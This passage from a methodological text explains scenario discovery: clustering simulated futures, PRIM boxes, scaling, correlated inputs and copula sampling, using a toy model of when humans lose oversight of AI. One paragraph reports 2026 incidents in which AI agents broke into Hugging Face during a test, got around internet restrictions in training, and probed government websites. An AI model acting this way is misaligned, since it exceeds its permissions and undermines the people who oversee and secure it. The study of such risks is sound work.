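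*Hierarchical clustering* usually works from the bottom up. Each case starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The analyst can draw the merges as a tree and cut it at any height, so she doesn't have to choose the number of clusters beforehand. She must still choose how to measure distance when a cluster has more than one member. Suppose four runs reach automated coding in 2028, 2030, 2033 and 2037. If the distance between two clusters is the gap between their nearest members, the last two clusters before the final merge are {2028, 2030, 2033} and {2037}. If it is the gap between their farthest members, they are {2028, 2030} and {2033, 2037}.

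The method also needs the distance between every pair of cases. An ensemble of 1,000 runs has 499,500 pairs, and one of 20,000 runs has almost 200 million. Steinmann notes that hierarchical methods are therefore limited to smaller datasets.

### How units and scaling change the clusters

Both methods depend on distances, and distances depend on units. Take three more invented runs, in which the model calculates both the date and the length of takeoff:

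| Run | Automated coding | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 6 months |
| B | 2028 | 36 months |
| C | 2033 | 6 months |

Changing the unit of one column can change how the same futures are grouped. If an analyst records dates in years and takeoff in months, A is 30 units from B and 5 from C. When she asks for two clusters, she gets B on its own and A and C in a cluster she might call "fast takeoff". If she records both in years, A is 2.5 units from B and still 5 from C, so A and B form a cluster she might call "early automation".

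The standard remedy is to divide each outcome by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies across the ensemble. The result then no longer depends on the units, but it does depend on which other runs are in the ensemble. If the standard deviation is four years for dates and one year for takeoff, A is 2.5 from B and 1.25 from C, so A joins C. If it is two years for both, A is 1.25 from B and 2.5 from C, so A joins B. If the ensemble contains only these three runs, A is equally far from B and C. Since the spread of outcomes comes largely from the input ranges the analyst chose, widening the range of one input can rearrange the clusters without changing any existing run.

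Scaling the variables means deciding how many years of delay count as much as a given change in takeoff. Someone planning a research budget and someone planning emergency powers could reasonably choose different ratios. Stating the ratio and showing the results under a different one would be better than accepting the software's default.

Outcomes that move together cause a related problem. If the analyst adds the date when AI systems match human researchers, and that date nearly always falls a few months after coding is automated, the clustering in effect counts timing twice.

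### Comparing whole trajectories

Steinmann distinguishes three ways to compare time series, and the choice among them affects the resulting groups as much as the choice of units does. The analyst can extract features, such as the average or the number of peaks, and compare those; compare the series value by value; or fit a simple statistical model to each series and compare the models.

Suppose an AI forecasting model gives the percentage of AI research tasks that AI systems carry out in each of six years. In the first run, the percentage jumps early, with values of 10, 10, 90, 90, 90 and 90. In the second, it jumps late, with values of 10, 10, 10, 10, 90 and 90. In the third, it rises steadily, with values of 10, 26, 42, 58, 74 and 90.

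| Distance measure | Early jump to late jump | Early jump to steady rise | Late jump to steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of yearly gaps | 160 | 112 | 112 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0 | 96 | 96 |

A comparison of end points can't tell the three runs apart. Adding up the yearly gaps makes the two jumps the least similar pair. *Dynamic time warping* makes them identical, because it can stretch or compress time. It matches each value in one series with one or more values in the other, keeping them in order, and finds the matching with the smallest total gap. If *x*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ are values in the two series, the smallest total up to that point is

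D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1)

and the distance between the series is the value of D at their last points.

Dynamic time warping is useful when the shape of events matters more than their date. A forecaster who wants to know whether progress comes in a jump would want the two jumps grouped together. But a government that needs two years to set up an inspection regime might care most about the delay between the jumps, which warping removes.

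*A Benchmark Study on Time Series Clustering* (Javed, Lee and Rizzo) compares eight clustering methods and three types of distance on a standard archive of time series. The series come with known classes, so the methods can be scored against them. Simulated AI futures have no known classes, so the forecaster has to justify her choice of distance by the question she is asking.

As a partial substitute, Steinmann tested the two-stage method on models whose behaviour mathematicians can work out exactly. One describes an insect population and another an oscillating chemical reaction, and both change behaviour abruptly at known input values. Clustering the trajectories and running PRIM on each cluster recovered the regions between those values reasonably well, without any analysis of the equations. In a far more complex model of future oil prices, the method could not recover the exact regions,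 but it still found boxes that predicted distinct kinds of behaviour.

Steinmann, Auping and Kwakkel (2020) turned this into a general method, using six clusters, in *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering*. They argue that reducing each run to a single value can hide changes over time that matter to a decision. They also compare the boxes. Where the boxes for two clusters overlap, the same inputs can lead to either kind of behaviour, so a policy aimed at one should account for the other.

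### A full example with 1,000 runs

In *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024) applied the method to two outcomes at once. Their model describes a fictional protest movement and has 20 uncertain inputs. They ran it 1,000 times, with inputs spread evenly over their ranges, and recorded the number of protests and the number of experienced protesters over time. After scaling each outcome, they grouped the runs into five clusters using k-means with dynamic time warping. They then ran PRIM on each cluster, letting it restrict only the four most influential inputs. For each cluster they took the first box to reach 80% density, or the densest box if none did.

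| Cluster | Runs | Inputs restricted | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 314 | 2 | 67% | 82% |
| Hidden threat | 82 | 4 | 61% | 76% |
| Intensity | 70 | 4 | 51% | 27% |
| Indifference | 183 | 4 | 30% | 81% |
| Flickering | 351 | 3 | 56% | 81% |

In the "Waves" cluster, protests surge, almost die out and then return. In the "Hidden threat" cluster, there are few protests, but a large core of experienced members keeps the movement alive. Counting protests alone would not reveal this core.

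The input rules are less satisfactory. In the thesis, Steinmann expected the clusters' regions to fill the whole input space, because every run belongs to a cluster. In the protest study, however, 321 of the 1,000 runs lie outside all five boxes. The published coverage figures imply that roughly 550 runs lie in the box for their own cluster and about 130 lie only in boxes for other clusters. Steinmann and colleagues explain that the inputs of the 321 runs are hard to tell apart from those of runs in other clusters, and that these runs do not show a sixth kind of behavior.

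The team also ran the model on new inputs drawn from each box, compared the new trajectories with the original clusters by eye, and found them similar. That can't have been a strict test for "Intensity", because at a density of 27%, nearly three out of four new runs from that box should behave like some other cluster.

### How many clusters, and whether they exist

J can't determine the number of clusters, because the best achievable J never rises as *k* increases, and it reaches zero when every case has a cluster to itself. Analysts often plot J against *k* and look for the point where the improvement levels off. Another common check is the *silhouette*, which compares a case's average distance from the other members of its own cluster, *a*, with its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster, *b*:

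silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A case with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5 scores 0.6. A score near zero means the case lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative score suggests it is in the wrong cluster.

The number of clusters also has to suit readers. Steinmann and colleagues chose five clusters by trying out the later steps of the analysis, and they cite advice to present four to six scenarios. People tend to read three scenarios as high, medium and low, while seven is close to the limit of working memory. These are good reasons to put five scenarios in a report, but they aren't evidence that the model produces five kinds of future.

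An ensemble may not contain distinct kinds of future. Suppose its dates of automated coding are spread evenly from 2027 to 2047. These data have no groups, but k-means with *k* = 2 will still split them at 2037 and reduce J by 75%. With *k* = 4 it reduces J by 94%. The analyst could then write four distinct stories about "the late 2020s", "the mid-2030s" and so on, although a run from December 2036 is much closer to one from January 2037, in the next group, than to one from 2032, in its own. To guard against this, she can cluster artificial data with the same ranges but no groups, and check whether J falls further for the real ensemble.

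Resampling tests whether clusters are stable. The analyst draws a new set of runs from the ensemble, clusters them, and matches each original cluster with the new one it most resembles. Counting only runs that appear in both sets, she divides the number of runs the two clusters share by the number in at least one of them. If the clusters have 60 and 50 members and share 44, the score is 44 ÷ 66, or 67%. A cluster that scores low shouldn't become a scenario.

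Passing a resampling test is weaker evidence than failing one. In the example with evenly spread dates, almost every large resample would split near 2037, so the two clusters would be very stable even though there is no gap between them. Resampling also keeps the same outcomes, scaling and distance measure, so forecasters have to vary those separately. They can still use clusters that divide up a continuous range, much as people use income brackets, as long as they don't claim to have discovered the boundaries.

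### Several routes to one outcome

Runs in the same cluster share an outcome but may have very different inputs. Climate researchers found that different combinations of population and economic growth could lead to similar greenhouse gas emissions. In a model of AI development, humans might lose oversight in the late 2030s in one run because computing power grew very fast, and in another because growth was moderate and governments dismantled their inspection regimes. The two runs could follow almost the same trajectory. Stricter inspection would be an obvious remedy in the second case but might come too late in the first.

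In the second stage of the method, a single box may describe such a cluster badly. Low density or coverage is therefore a reason to check whether the inputs within the cluster form separate groups and, if they do, to use more than one box.

Jafino and Kwakkel (2021), in *A novel concurrent approach for multiclass scenario discovery using Multivariate Regression Trees*, tried to avoid the problem by finding outcome groups and input rules together. They studied how the profitability of farms in Vietnam's Mekong Delta might differ from place to place, so each run produced a pattern of inequality rather than a single number. They first clustered the patterns and then looked for the inputs that best explained each cluster. They compared this two-stage method with a *multivariate regression tree*, which works like CART but predicts several outcomes at once. Instead of Gini impurity, the tree minimises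 the same kind of sum of squares as k-means, but it can only form groups defined by ranges of inputs.

The two approaches separated the inequality patterns about equally well. The tree separated the inputs significantly better, but it produced more regions, and Jafino and Kwakkel say that analysts have to work harder to draw policy lessons from them. Some extra regions are likely because a tree with simple splits will usually put two different routes to the same outcome in separate regions. Knowing that the routes differ is useful to anyone choosing a policy. A practical compromise would be to keep the regions separate when considering remedies and merge those with similar outcomes when describing the futures to readers.

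### Why a cluster's share of runs is not its probability

Like density, a cluster's share of runs depends on how the analyst samples the inputs. "Flickering" contains 351 of the 1,000 protest runs, but Steinmann and colleagues warn against reading this as a 35% chance that such a movement will flicker, because they sampled the inputs uniformly to explore the model.

To turn shares into probabilities, an analyst needs a joint distribution for the inputs that she can defend. She can sample from it or reweight existing runs. Each run's weight is the probability density of its inputs under that distribution, divided by their density under the rule used to sample them. A cluster's probability is then the sum of its members' weights divided by the sum of all weights.

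For example, suppose 1,000 runs are split evenly between slow and fast growth in computing power. A "loss of oversight" cluster contains 50 of the slow-growth runs and 250 of the fast-growth runs, which is 30% of the ensemble. If the evidence supports only a 20% chance of fast growth, each fast run gets a weight of 0.4 and each slow run a weight of 1.6. The cluster's probability falls to (50 × 1.6 + 250 × 0.4) ÷ 1,000, or 18%. Running k-means again with these weights might also change the clusters, because J adds up distances over runs, so heavily sampled regions pull the centres towards them.

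Some energy researchers start by assigning probabilities to their models' inputs. *Representing Socio-Economic Uncertainty in Human System Models* (2022) pairs scenario discovery with Monte Carlo sampling, which draws each input at random from a stated distribution. The inputs include the cost of advanced energy technologies, population growth and productivity. Morris and Cox (2023), in *Application of Scenario Discovery Techniques to Probabilistic Ensembles*, also apply scenario discovery to ensembles of runs sampled this way. The share of runs in a cluster then estimates that cluster's probability, but only to the extent that one accepts the model and the distributions.

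### Choosing a few futures to present

Most readers will see only a handful of futures. Steinmann suggests selecting these reference futures by taking the centre of each cluster. The selection depends on the analyst's choice of distance measure, and random starts can change the clusters, so Steinmann overstates the method's merits in calling it deterministic and objective.

The average of several runs can also describe a future that none of them produced. The year-by-year average of the early jump and the late jump is 10, 10, 50, 50, 90 and 90 percent. In that average, AI systems do half of all research tasks for two years, which happens in neither run. A safer representative is the *medoid*, the run with the smallest total distance to the other runs in its cluster. Because the medoid is a single run, the analyst can trace how its inputs led to its outcomes.

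Central runs are typical by design, so showing only them may leave out the futures people most need to consider. If three runs in a cluster of 300 end in disaster, the medoid will almost certainly be one of the other 297. An analyst who cares more about range can pick one run, add the run farthest from it, and keep adding whichever run is farthest from all already chosen. This method finds extreme runs, including some that result from errors in the model, so it is best to inspect each one before presenting it.

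Baader, Moret and colleagues (2023), in *Streamlining Energy Transition Scenarios to Key Policy Decisions*, present ranges of outcomes instead of single runs. They started with 1,000 simulated futures in which global warming stays below 2°C, and chose five outcomes that policymakers could act on. They then used a decision tree to split the runs by these outcomes. Two splits, on how far heating and industry switch to electricity, produced three storylines. They separately found that two of the model's 18 uncertain inputs were enough to explain which storyline a run ended up in. These were the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases and the responsiveness of energy demand to factors such as economic growth. The storylines that relied heavily on fossil fuels occurred when both inputs were low, so a government that chose one would be relying on both being low. The same method reduced 441 designs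 for a European energy system to three decisions. Baader and colleagues point out that the tree shows trade-offs only between the outcomes someone chose to include.

Another way to get a varied set of futures is to define in advance when two futures count as different. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) does this with automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. The user specifies the starting situation, the events that can occur, what each event changes, and a few *drivers*, the factors that distinguish one future from another. The program finds every combination of driver values reachable within a set number of events and returns one chain of events for each. It does not rank the futures by likelihood, so it does not favor familiar ones.

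In one test, Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled conflict among six countries, starting from their relations on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, which allows 32,768 combinations of war and peace. With at most five events, the program returned eight scenarios. Three wars had broken out among these countries by January 2026, and each appears at the end of one of the scenarios. This result is encouraging, but the researchers published the model after those wars had begun, so it was not a forecast. A second test, on shipping routes, included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

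*Polyscene* compares only final states, so when several chains of events lead to the same final state, it keeps only one. A version for AI with human oversight as its only driver would return a single account of how humans lost oversight, without showing that there were others.

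## What correlated inputs do to the results

The model's three inputs are compute growth (*g*), takeoff speed (*s*) and governance capacity (*v*). If they vary independently, the box with *g* and *s* above 0.5 and *v* below 0.5 has a coverage of 62.5% and a density of 83.3%. If two of the inputs are correlated, coverage and density can change even though the model and the box stay the same.

### Dependence, interaction and correlated outcomes

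It is easy to confuse dependence between inputs with interaction inside the model or with correlation between outcomes.

*Dependence between inputs* concerns how often each combination of values goes into the model. If fast compute growth (*g*) usually comes with a short takeoff (*s*), *g* and *s* are dependent.

*Interaction* is a property of the model: two inputs interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. The inputs don't interact in the score *g* + *s* − *v*, because raising *g* by 0.1 always adds 0.1. They do interact in the yes-or-no outcome, because raising *g* from 0.6 to 0.7 moves a case into loss of oversight only if *s* − *v* lies between 0.3 and 0.4.

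*Correlation between outcomes* arises when a model calculates several results from the same inputs. For example, fast compute growth may bring forward both the date when coding is automated and the date when AI systems match human researchers. The two dates will then be correlated across the ensemble even if the analyst drew every input independently, so the correlation is not evidence that the inputs are dependent.

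Correlated inputs can matter even when the inputs hardly interact, as a simple model of a cooling cup of coffee shows. *Sensitivity analysis of high-dimensional models with correlated inputs* (Kardoš, Edeling and colleagues, 2025) models coffee cooling from 95°C with two uncertain inputs, the rate at which the cup loses heat and the temperature of the room, which hardly interacted. When the inputs were independent, the heat-loss rate accounted for most of the variation in the coffee's temperature over the first 75 minutes, and room temperature accounted for most of it after that. By the end of the 200-minute run, the coffee had reached room temperature and the heat-loss rate no longer explained any of the variation.

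The researchers then gave the two inputs a correlation of 0.4. This made the heat-loss rate also help predict the final temperature, because a high rate tended to go with a warm room. With independent inputs, faster heat loss meant cooler coffee, but late in the correlated run it went with warmer coffee.

This study examined sensitivity analysis, which ranks inputs by how much they affect a result, and did not use PRIM. The same problem applies to PRIM, though, because it also identifies which inputs matter from the combinations in the sample.

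### Where the independence comes from

PRIM makes no formal assumption that inputs are independent. Each cut only requires counting the cases in a slice, which works just as well on correlated data. Dazard and Rao, in *PRIM-RPCA*, even designed a variant for data that are noisy and correlated, as genomic data often are. (The quasi-p-value does assume independence, but between cases. A thousand separate draws from a distribution in which *g* and *s* are correlated satisfy it.)

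Analysts usually make the inputs independent when they generate the cases, before they run PRIM. Ordinary Latin hypercube sampling pairs the values of different inputs at random, so the inputs are almost uncorrelated. Coverage and density are then calculated by counting cases in that sample. PRIM may describe the sample very well, but its results don't show whether the sample resembles the world.

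The inputs in test data also tend to be independent. ter Horst and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling for their trial, and the irrelevant inputs that users can add to their test shapes are independent and uniform. Such a test can show whether an algorithm ignores an input that is pure noise. An irrelevant input that is correlated with a relevant one is probably harder to ignore, and AI forecasters are likely to have such inputs.

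### One box in five ensembles

Suppose the analyst keeps the model and the box but changes how takeoff speed relates to compute growth. Governance capacity stays independent of both.

| Relation between *s* and *g* | Humans lose oversight | Share of cases in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16.7% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| *s* = *g* in half the cases, independent in the rest | 20.8% | 18.75% | 70% | 77.8% |
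| *s* = *g* always | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| *s* = 1 − *g* in half the cases, independent in the rest | 8.3% | 6.25% | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| *s* = 1 − *g* always | 0% | 0% | undefined | undefined |

Each input is still spread evenly from 0 to 1 in all five ensembles, so checking the inputs one at a time would show no difference between the ensembles.

When *s* always equals *g*, the average of *g* + *s* − *v* remains 0.5, but the values spread more widely because a high *s* can no longer make up for a low *g*. More cases therefore pass the threshold of 1, and the share in which humans lose oversight rises from 16.7% to 25%. The same change lowers density inside the box. With *g* at 0.55, an independent *s* might be 0.9, and humans would then lose oversight unless governance capacity, *v*, is close to the top of the box's range. If *s* is also 0.55, they lose it only when *v* is below 0.1.

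The limit on *s* also becomes redundant when *s* always equals *g*, since every case with *g* above 0.5 already has *s* above 0.5. Dropping the limit does cut density in the other two ensembles, from 83.3% to 50% in the independent one and from 77.8% to 62.5% in the half-and-half one in the second row. The importance of takeoff speed in the box therefore depends on the sampling as well as on the model, where its role is the same throughout.

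If *s* always equals 1 − *g*, then *g* + *s* − *v* equals 1 − *v*, which never exceeds 1, so humans never lose oversight. The box is empty because *g* and *s* can't both be above 0.5.

### Combinations that never or rarely occur

The last row of the table shows the worst mistake an analyst could make here. If takeoff speed and compute growth were perfectly negatively correlated and she sampled them independently, she would report a box with good coverage and very good density, even though no possible future would lie inside it.

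Neither ratio would warn her. In the fourth row, half of the ensemble consists of cases where *s* equals 1 − *g*. Those cases all lie outside the box, and humans keep oversight in every one, so they don't enter the calculation of coverage or density. Both ratios are the same as in the independent ensemble, while the share of cases in the box halves from 12.5% to 6.25% and the share in which humans lose oversight halves from 16.7% to 8.3%. Anyone who reports only coverage and density leaves out both of the numbers that changed. (The match between the two rows comes from this particular mixture. A smoother negative correlation would usually change coverage and density as well.)

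Most dependence is weaker than this and changes how often a combination occurs without ruling it out. The effect can still be large, especially for extreme outcomes. If *g* and *s* are independent, both exceed 0.9 in 1% of cases. If they are always equal, both exceed it in 10%. Making them equal also multiplies the share of cases where the score, *g* + *s* − *v*, exceeds 1 by a factor of 1.5. The share with severe losses of oversight, where the score exceeds 1.2, rises from 8.5% to 16%, and the share above 1.5 triples, from about 2.1% to 6.3%. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence may therefore misjudge the frequency of the most severe losses much more than the frequency of losses overall.

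Energy researchers face a similar risk. Kardoš and colleagues note that the costs of liquid fuels and natural gas account for most of the variance in the total cost of an energy system, and that these costs are often tightly correlated. Methods that ignore the correlation may underestimate the threat of power shortages and overloaded lines. Ignoring correlation can also lead to overestimates, as it does in the toy model when fast growth and short takeoffs seldom coincide.

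### Which input gets the credit

When inputs are correlated, one can replace another in the definition of a box. In the ensemble where *s* always equals *g*, the box with *g* above 0.75 and *v* below 0.5 has perfect density and covers half of the cases of interest. The box with *s* above 0.75 and *v* below 0.5 contains exactly the same cases, so PRIM has no basis for choosing between them. An analyst could call the first "fast compute growth under weak governance" and the second "short takeoff under weak governance", and readers might draw different conclusions depending on which name they saw.

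Correlated inputs can also make the resampling check misleading. If PRIM restricts only *g* in half the runs and only *s* in the other half, each input appears in just 50% of the boxes. The analyst might dismiss both as unreliable, although every run restricted one of them.

Survey data contain less extreme examples. Mathéi (2013), in *PRIM related correlations*, a set of workshop slides, reports early results from a marketing survey with 9,409 respondents. He used PRIM to find the people with the highest incomes, limiting the box to three variables, and then replaced the most important one, whether the household had two incomes. Replacing it with householder status raised the box's average score by 3%. The replacement that best preserved the original group was marital status, which lowered the score by only 2%. Even so, the old and new boxes shared just 57% of the people who were in either,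 so two boxes that are about equally good by PRIM's own standard can describe rather different groups.

Sensitivity analysis deals with correlated inputs by reporting two indices for each input. In the version that Kardoš and colleagues use, the *full* index includes an input's own effect and the effects of everything correlated with it, while the *independent* index includes only what the other inputs can't explain. As the correlation between heat loss and room temperature approached 1, the late full index for heat loss rose towards 1 and the independent index for room temperature fell to 0. At that point, either input explains the result equally well. A PRIM box doesn't provide these two indices. It may restrict one input and leave out the other, which can easily lead readers to think the other doesn't matter.

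A limit that looks redundant may also be worth keeping because the correlation that makes it redundant could break. Suppose the analyst reports "*g* above 0.75 and *v* below 0.5". This box has perfect density as long as *s* equals *g*, but that condition isn't part of the rule. If the two inputs later become independent, the density drops to 62.5%. If she also requires *s* above 0.75, density remains 100%, although the box then covers less than a fifth of the cases of interest.

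This matters most when someone uses a box to choose a policy. A box describes which inputs go with an outcome in the ensemble, but changing one of those inputs may not change the outcome. For example, nobody would expect changing a household's householder status to raise its income. ter Horst and colleagues mostly word this carefully, describing boxes as regions "strongly associated with" outcomes, but in their introduction they also refer to input conditions "that could cause them". The gap between association and causation is small, at least within the model, when an analyst varies the inputs independently, but it can be wide when the inputs are correlated.

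For example, suppose *s* always equals *g*, so that humans lose oversight in 25% of cases, and governments then agree to cap *g* at 0.5. If fast compute growth causes short takeoff, the cap also holds *s* down, and humans never lose oversight. But if *s* and *g* were equal because both depended on something else, such as the amount of money flowing into AI, the cap leaves *s* unchanged, and humans still lose oversight in 12.5% of cases. The ensemble before the cap is the same under both explanations, so no algorithm could tell from the cases alone which one is right.

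The coffee model's results are easy to misread in a similar way. Kardoš and colleagues justify the correlation by supposing that a warmer room makes the cup's material lose heat more efficiently. Because the room affects the cup and not the other way round, pouring the coffee into a thinner cup would not make it end up warmer, although the correlated analysis seems to suggest that it would.

### Why inputs to AI forecasts move together

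An AI company that earns more can buy more chips and hire more researchers, so a model's inputs for compute growth and research staff should tend to rise and fall together. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the combined capital spending plans of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for 2026 at about $725 billion, 77% more than the year before.

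These figures support the link but don't measure its strength. Two quantities that both grow quickly will be correlated over time whether or not they are linked, and investors pay for some of the chips before any revenue arrives. A forecaster needs to know how the inputs vary together across possible futures, but the record contains only one history. A year in which revenue fell sharply would be a better test, because it would show whether spending on compute and researchers fell too.

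Algorithmic progress, meaning better results from the same amount of computing power, may also depend on compute, because researchers have to test new ideas and some show their value only in large training runs. If chips are the bottleneck, a future with little compute will also have slow algorithmic progress, and scenarios that combine slow compute growth with very fast algorithmic progress make no sense. But researchers short of chips also have more reason to look for efficient methods, which would weaken the correlation or even reverse it. It is plausible that scarce compute slows algorithmic progress, but the strength of the effect is a conjecture, so setting it to a single number in a model is a substantial assumption.

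Governance is different because it can react to what AI systems do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got around restrictions on internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, more capable systems caused incidents that led to tighter control and less training.

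The pauses are documented, but it is still a conjecture that governance generally strengthens as capability grows. A few decisions by one company can't establish it, and a company pausing its own training is not the same as a government imposing inspections. Governance could also weaken as capability grows, if competing companies and governments relax their rules for fear of falling behind.

In the three-input model, the direction of this link strongly affects how often humans lose oversight. Suppose that *s* is independent and governance capacity keeps pace exactly with compute growth, so that *v* always equals *g*. Then *g* + *s* − *v* is just *s*, and humans never lose oversight. If governance instead weakens exactly as growth speeds up, so that *v* equals 1 − *g*, they lose it in 25% of cases. Governance capacity is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both ensembles, so even a careful estimate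 of that range alone leaves the chance of losing oversight anywhere from 0 to 25%.

An analyst sets a model's inputs before calculating a future, so a reaction that happens partway through that future isn't strictly an input. The model can instead calculate governance year by year from the incidents that occur, with the speed of the reaction as the input. Some of the dependence between incidents and governance then comes from the model's calculations rather than from correlated inputs.

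### The case for sampling unlikely combinations

Many analysts sample inputs independently on purpose. As Reed (2020) explains in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, when people can't agree on how likely different futures are, analysts first treat all sampled futures as equally likely, then judge their relevance and likelihood with the people affected.

Independent sampling is a good way to search for failures because it includes combinations of inputs that past correlations would rule out. Suppose that compute growth and takeoff speed had always moved in opposite directions, and an analyst built that relation into her ensemble. She would find no cases in which humans lose oversight and might tell a government that it had nothing to worry about. With an independent ensemble, she would see that the danger appears as soon as the relation breaks down. Such relations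 could well break down, for example if AI systems take over research that used to need people. Leaving out a combination that later occurs could do great harm, and including a strange one takes little more than computing time.

The defence doesn't justify treating the size of a box as a probability. A box's size, like a cluster's share of runs, depends on the sampling, and the table gives shares from zero to 25% for the same box. Reed's approach postpones the judgement about likelihood, but someone still has to make it before using the box in a forecast. This step is easy to skip because a percentage already looks like a finished estimate.

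Independent sampling can also change the findings that seem least likely to depend on probabilities, such as which inputs matter. Julianne Quinn and colleagues, including Reed, tested this in 2020 on the Upper Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of holders of water rights may face shortages during droughts. According to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, they argue that supposedly neutral analyses contain hidden assumptions about the ranges of uncertain inputs and the correlations between them. They compared four ways of generating futures. Some used climate projections, some used reconstructions of the distant past, and others varied conditions around those of the past century without favouring any combination.

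The choice of design strongly affected how shortages were distributed among water users and which inputs planners would do best to monitor for early signs of trouble. Planners use such analyses to decide what to measure, so the hidden assumptions could lead them to monitor the wrong inputs. The toy model shows the same effect on a small scale. A forecaster has good reason to track both compute growth and takeoff speed when they are independent, but tracking either one is enough if the two are always equal.

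Reed also describes work by Antonia Hadjimichael and colleagues, who added human demand for water to the climate inputs. They found that neighbouring farmers with similar water rights can differ dramatically in vulnerability. Summarising a basin, or a world with AI, with a single outcome can hide who is harmed by a failure.

The Colorado study is the closest thing to a real-world test of the toy model's result, and it used a detailed model of an actual river basin. It doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, though, because its designs also covered different ranges of conditions. Quinn and colleagues conclude that planners should work with several competing hypotheses, since nobody can know which set of futures is most plausible. Reed goes further and says that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems, so analysts should vary the sampling design as well as the inputs. That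 seems like sound advice for AI forecasts, where even the sign of the link between capability and governance is uncertain. A box that appears only when every input is independent is a weak basis for warning people about a risk, and a weaker one for reassuring them.

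## Methods for correlated inputs and their tests

To test a box under different correlations, an analyst can draw new cases from a distribution that includes them, reweight the existing cases, or change the model so that it produces the correlations itself. Rotating the axes before running PRIM solves a different problem, because it leaves the cases and their weights unchanged.

### Drawing cases from a joint distribution

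A *joint distribution* gives the probability of every combination of input values. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, so an expert would have to supply 1,023 probabilities to specify the distribution directly. A *copula* describes how high or low values of one input go with high or low values of another, so the expert can describe each input separately. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, recommend copulas to reduce the number of judgements. With one correlation per pair, ten inputs need 45 correlations and ten separate distributions.

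The method relies on a theorem that Abe Sklar proved in 1959. Any joint distribution *F* of inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ has the form

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

where Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that input *i* is no higher than xᵢ, in other words its percentile. The copula *C* is the joint distribution of the percentiles. It contains all the dependence and nothing about units or ranges.

The *Gaussian copula* uses the dependence found in the multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve for several variables. An analyst can sample from it in five steps:

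1. Choose a distribution for each input and a rank correlation ρ for each pair. (Rank correlation compares the order of the values and ignores their size.)
2. Convert each rank correlation to r = 2 sin(πρ/6), the matching correlation for normal variables.
3. Draw one normal number per input, with those correlations. For two inputs, draw independent numbers z₁ and z₂, then set y₁ = z₁ and y₂ = r·z₁ + √(1 − r²)·z₂.
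4. Convert each *y* to its percentile on the standard bell curve.
5. Give each input the value at that percentile of its own distribution.

Suppose *r* is 0.5, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0. Then y₁ is 1, at the 84th percentile, and y₂ is 0.5, at the 69th. If the analyst thinks training compute will grow by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, with all values equally likely, the 84th percentile is a factor of about 5.4. Repeating steps 3 to 5 produces the ensemble. *Modeling Correlated Discrete Uncertainties in Event Trees with Copulas* (Wang, Dyer and Butler, 2016) extends the approach to inputs with a few distinct states, such as no, voluntary or mandatory inspection.

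For AI futures, the correlations between inputs have to come mostly from expert judgement. Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students to judge the correlations between three pairs of financial returns, using three kinds of question. The average error was about 0.25 for each kind. The students estimated the correlation between two American stock indices at about 0.8, but it was 0.95.

One of the questions was about the *concordance probability*, which is the probability that if A is higher than B on one measure, it is also higher on the other. This is easy to picture for the heights and weights of two men, but for compute growth and takeoff speed, an expert would have to imagine two separate histories of AI. Clemen and Reilly warn that the method may be less useful for one-time events, such as the extinction of a species.

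They also tested whether errors of this size matter, using an invented airline deciding whether to buy an aircraft. Treating its four uncertain inputs as independent hardly changed the expected profit but overstated the standard deviation by 17%. They then shifted each nonzero correlation up or down by 0.25 or left it alone, which gave 81 combinations. Five were mathematically impossible, because correlations chosen pair by pair can contradict one another. In half of the other 76, the expected profit was within 7% of the original. But when they allowed any possible set of correlations, expected profit ranged from about $6,600 to $22,000.

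Rough correlations may therefore be good enough for estimating an average, but they are less useful for extremes, because a single number doesn't specify where in the range the inputs depend on each other. Suppose takeoff speed (*s*) is unrelated to compute growth (*g*) in most futures, but the fastest tenth of compute growth happens only when AI systems already do most AI research, so takeoff is also very fast. The three-input model can represent this by setting *s* equal to *g* whenever *g* is above 0.9, and otherwise drawing *s* independently from 0 to 0.9. The rank correlation is only 0.27, yet both inputs are in their top tenth in 10% of cases. With a Gaussian copula that has the same rank correlation, both are in their top tenth in about 2% of cases.

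Other copulas allow a stronger link at one end of the range. To choose among them, the analyst needs to ask experts about the extremes directly, for example how likely a very short takeoff would be if compute growth were very fast.

### Reweighting cases that already exist

When each run takes hours, an analyst may prefer to reweight her existing cases rather than run new ones. As with the clusters earlier, each case's weight is its new joint density divided by its old one. If she drew the inputs independently and isn't changing their marginal distributions, the weight is the density of the new copula at that case. Weighted coverage is the total weight of the cases of interest inside the box, divided by the total weight of all cases of interest. Weighted density has the same numerator, divided by the total weight of all cases in the box.

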